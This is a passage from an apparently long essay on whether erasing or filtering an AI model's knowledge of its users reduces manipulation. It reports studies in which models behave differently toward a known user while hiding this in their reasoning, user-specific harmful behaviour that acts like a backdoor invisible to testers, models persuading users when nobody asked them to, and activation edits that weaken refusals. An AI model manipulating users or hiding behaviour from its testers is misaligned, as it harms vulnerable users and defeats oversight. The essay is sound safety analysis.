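Yan and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user, and each conversation ended with a request for five films. The direction to remove was the average difference in activations between the two versions.

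The edit worked best on the model Mistral. In conversations with hints about both race and gender, removing the gender direction cut the share of films associated with a gender by 17 percentage points, a little less than one film in each list of five. The share associated with race hardly changed. General ability suffered little, with accuracy on a broad test of knowledge falling by at most 2.8 points in any model. Telling a model to ignore demographics was usually less effective, and it sometimes moved Mistral's recommendations towards the stereotype.

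Clean results like this were uncommon. The edit significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 combinations of model and attribute, and it left content associated with the other attribute unaffected in only three of those seven. Removing the race direction from Qwen3, for example, reduced content associated with age almost as much as content associated with race.

The largest changes in Qwen3's recommendations also came from a very strong edit, with α = 5. This setting multiplies the part of the vector along v by 1 − 5 = −4 instead of removing it, so the 2 in the example becomes −8. Anyone who read along v could still recover the attribute by reversing the sign. At this strength, the edit probably works partly by pushing the model away from the stereotype, rather than by removing information about the user. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still find the attribute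 after the edit, and they acknowledge that their measures can't distinguish removal from concealment.

Other methods aim to remove information that a single direction misses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests one on short biographies, trying to erase each person's gender while preserving which of 28 professions they have. The researchers vary how strongly training enforces independence from gender and measure how much usefulness is lost. Some loss is unavoidable when gender and profession are correlated. If 90% of the nurses in the biographies are women, any vector that identifies someone as a nurse is also evidence that the person is a woman. Ruth's questions about hospital shifts create the same problem, because her assistant can't answer them well without representing facts that hint at who she is.

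Developers could correct the user model instead of erasing it. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports that models kept some stereotyped inferences even after users said they belonged to a different group, and that steering the models' activations towards the stated identity largely fixed this. The dashboard in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) gives users that control, letting them correct the chatbot's guesses about them and get a new answer. The dashboard would let Ruth catch a mistaken inference, but it requires a readable user model, which erasure is meant to remove.

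### The wrong attributes, and a side effect

These experiments measured changes in recommendations, predictions and answers, not persuasion. The demographic attributes that researchers most often try to erase may also be among the least useful to a manipulator, so erasing them might do little to reduce manipulation. In the conspiracy experiments, race, age and political identity did not reliably predict how far people's beliefs moved, while trust in AI did.

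Erasure also requires developers to list what to erase, and they would not have thought to include a liking for red, which the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to use as a cue.

Adding trust in AI to the list could cause a different problem. Holmov and colleagues found that the models they studied represented a user's trust in AI, tolerance of errors, style of interaction and apparent intentions along almost the same direction. (The average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means identical.) When the researchers edited Llama 3.1's judgment about intentions so that the user appeared well-meaning, the model refused the same harmful requests less often. Editing the user's apparent gender had no comparable effect. A developer who erased the information most useful for manipulating Ruth might therefore weaken the model's defenses against someone with bad intentions.

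Training a model not to talk about its user is no substitute for erasing its user model. Holmov and colleagues warn that the user model may go on influencing answers while becoming harder to inspect. Zhong and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. They compared how 24 models answered Amanda Askell and ordinary users. In their written reasoning, older models often mentioned who the user was, and one Chinese model did so in 64% of cases. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never did, but many still behaved differently towards her.

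### Filtering psychology out of the training text

If a model never learned how people think, there would be no need to erase that knowledge later. The nearest test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), which removed text related to biological weapons before training to see whether a model would stay ignorant of the subject even if someone later tried to teach it.

Their software first checked each document against a list of key terms. About 92% of documents passed and stayed in the training data. The strictest filter discarded all the others, while a less strict version sent some of them to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process.

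The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on one test of the removed knowledge, in which they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

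The filtered models could still use the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing it into the prompt. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, helped prevent this, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

Each part of this result would be harder to repeat for human psychology than for dangerous biology. The filter worked because the relevant facts were in a small share of documents with distinctive vocabulary, whereas text about what people want and fear is in novels, court judgments, product reviews and complaints about software. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents removes too much. Filtering smaller pieces would keep more text but damage it. For example, a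 filter would have to remove the last four words of "She took the job because she was bored", and the rest would no longer explain why she took the job.

Understanding language may also depend on understanding people. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models' theory of mind, their ability to attribute beliefs and desires to people, is functionally linked to their grasp of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If Ruth says "It's freezing in here" to an assistant that controls her heating, the assistant has to work out that she wants the temperature raised. A model without theory of mind might be worse at following her requests as well as at manipulating her.

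O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works only against precise knowledge, not against general tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behavior, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it. Manipulation depends on both knowledge and tendencies, since a model needs knowledge to find the argument that would upset a particular person but very little to flatter everyone.

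The protection would also be easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the difficulty of getting good training material may hold attackers back, and mention that their biology collection was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. But anyone who wanted to teach a model about people could use the books in almost any library. Users' messages would also put information about human behavior directly into the prompt, and the filtered biology models could still use information they were given there.

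A narrower filter could remove only material about influencing people, such as manuals on sales psychology or accounts of how abusers isolate their victims. This is closer to the biology case, and it might make the cruelest techniques harder for a model to reproduce. But it probably wouldn't make the model much less persuasive in general. In the 2025 political experiments, appeals to moral values and a canvassing method based on sympathetic listening and personal stories both made models less persuasive. Facts and evidence helped most, and the filter wouldn't remove those.

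O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of a model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. Applied to psychology, this could give an AI assistant for therapists material that a shopping assistant lacks. The shopping assistant would still have learned a great deal about people from the rest of its training text, so the two would differ in specialist knowledge.

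### Confining a system to subjects without people

A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins has no users to flatter. Developers can confine a system this way by restricting its training data, tasks and outputs. AlphaFold shows that such a system can do valuable science. Restricting a system like this is probably the most effective of the four measures for the systems it covers.

Whether removing the user model reduces manipulation depends on how developers score the system as well as on what the system models. Suppose a program forecasts morning traffic on two bridges using only vehicle counts, and drivers change their routes after reading the forecasts. If engineers repeatedly keep whichever version was most accurate over the past month, they may favor one whose forecasts settle drivers into predictable habits. The program would then steer people without any data about what they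 think. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, a network with one hidden layer shifted readers' interests, which shows that a system can do this without understanding psychology.

The score for a protein structure can come from a laboratory measurement that forecasts don't change, but the scores for a depression treatment or a transit plan depend partly on how people respond. Confinement is therefore most secure where people's reactions don't affect the score, a condition that excludes many useful applications of science.

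Confining a system to technical work also excludes Ruth's question about the job. A narrow science system doesn't make her assistant safer unless society gives up general assistants, and she and many others would have good reasons to object to that. Confinement could still matter for the most powerful future systems if their developers were willing to accept it. The worst-case argument is another reason for them to accept it, because it concerns what a system's goals represent, and a protein model doesn't need to represent what people fear most.

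### Whom the average leaves out

The 5% estimate is for an average person in a political conversation, but the strongest case for suppressing the user model concerns people who are far from average. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice, giving it to them alone increased the reward, but giving it to everyone would not have. In that case, removing the user model would remove all of the reward for harming the vulnerable minority, rather than 5% of it.

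Removing the user model gives vulnerable people less protection when an AI can easily recognize them as they talk. Recognizing them is harder when they are a small minority.

Removing profiles would also make a system easier to test. Williams and colleagues compare harmful behavior that appears only with certain users to a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input. They point out that users could create one by accident if their feedback taught a model to behave harmfully only when it saw their stored memories. A tester without Ruth's memories might never trigger it. Zhong and colleagues raise a similar concern that safety tests using made-up names and companies could miss behavior that depends on real identities. If a system received no identifying information, its behavior in a test would be a better guide to its behavior with Ruth.

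Another reason for caution is that assistants now build richer profiles than the persuasion trials tested, and some kinds of information could add much more to persuasion than demographic facts do.

Much influence, however, doesn't depend on knowing the person. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) examined everyday conversations with five language models and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of them, although nobody had asked the models to persuade. The models relied mainly on appeals to logic and figures, however the simulated user responded. Much of this may be ordinary explanation, and the audit counted techniques without measuring whether they changed anyone's mind. But a model that argues this way by default would still do so after a user deleted their profile.

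Protecting a person can also require a model of that person. Suppose a man tells an assistant in March that he has stopped drinking, then asks it in June to suggest wines for a dinner party. The assistant can ask whether he would like alternatives without alcohol, but only if it remembers the earlier conversation would it have a reason to. Yan and colleagues similarly point out that erasing a model's inference that a user is a child could remove suitable recommendations along with stereotyped ones. The penalty that kept simulated recommenders from shifting users' preferences also worked only because software could estimate what each user had originally wanted.

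Developers may be able to keep some of these benefits by withholding information about users only during training. A company that trained on users' feedback could leave profiles and memories out of the training conversations, even if the finished assistant used them. Users would then be more like paid annotators, about whom the model has no stored information, and training could not directly reward the model for treating people differently based on their profiles and memories. The conversations would still contain clues about users, so the company would also have to check whether the model had learned to respond to those clues. It could give the profile to a separate program that checks answers for harm and is not rewarded for the user's approval. The filter in the feedback experiments missed much of the subtler harm, so this arrangement would need testing before anyone relied on it.
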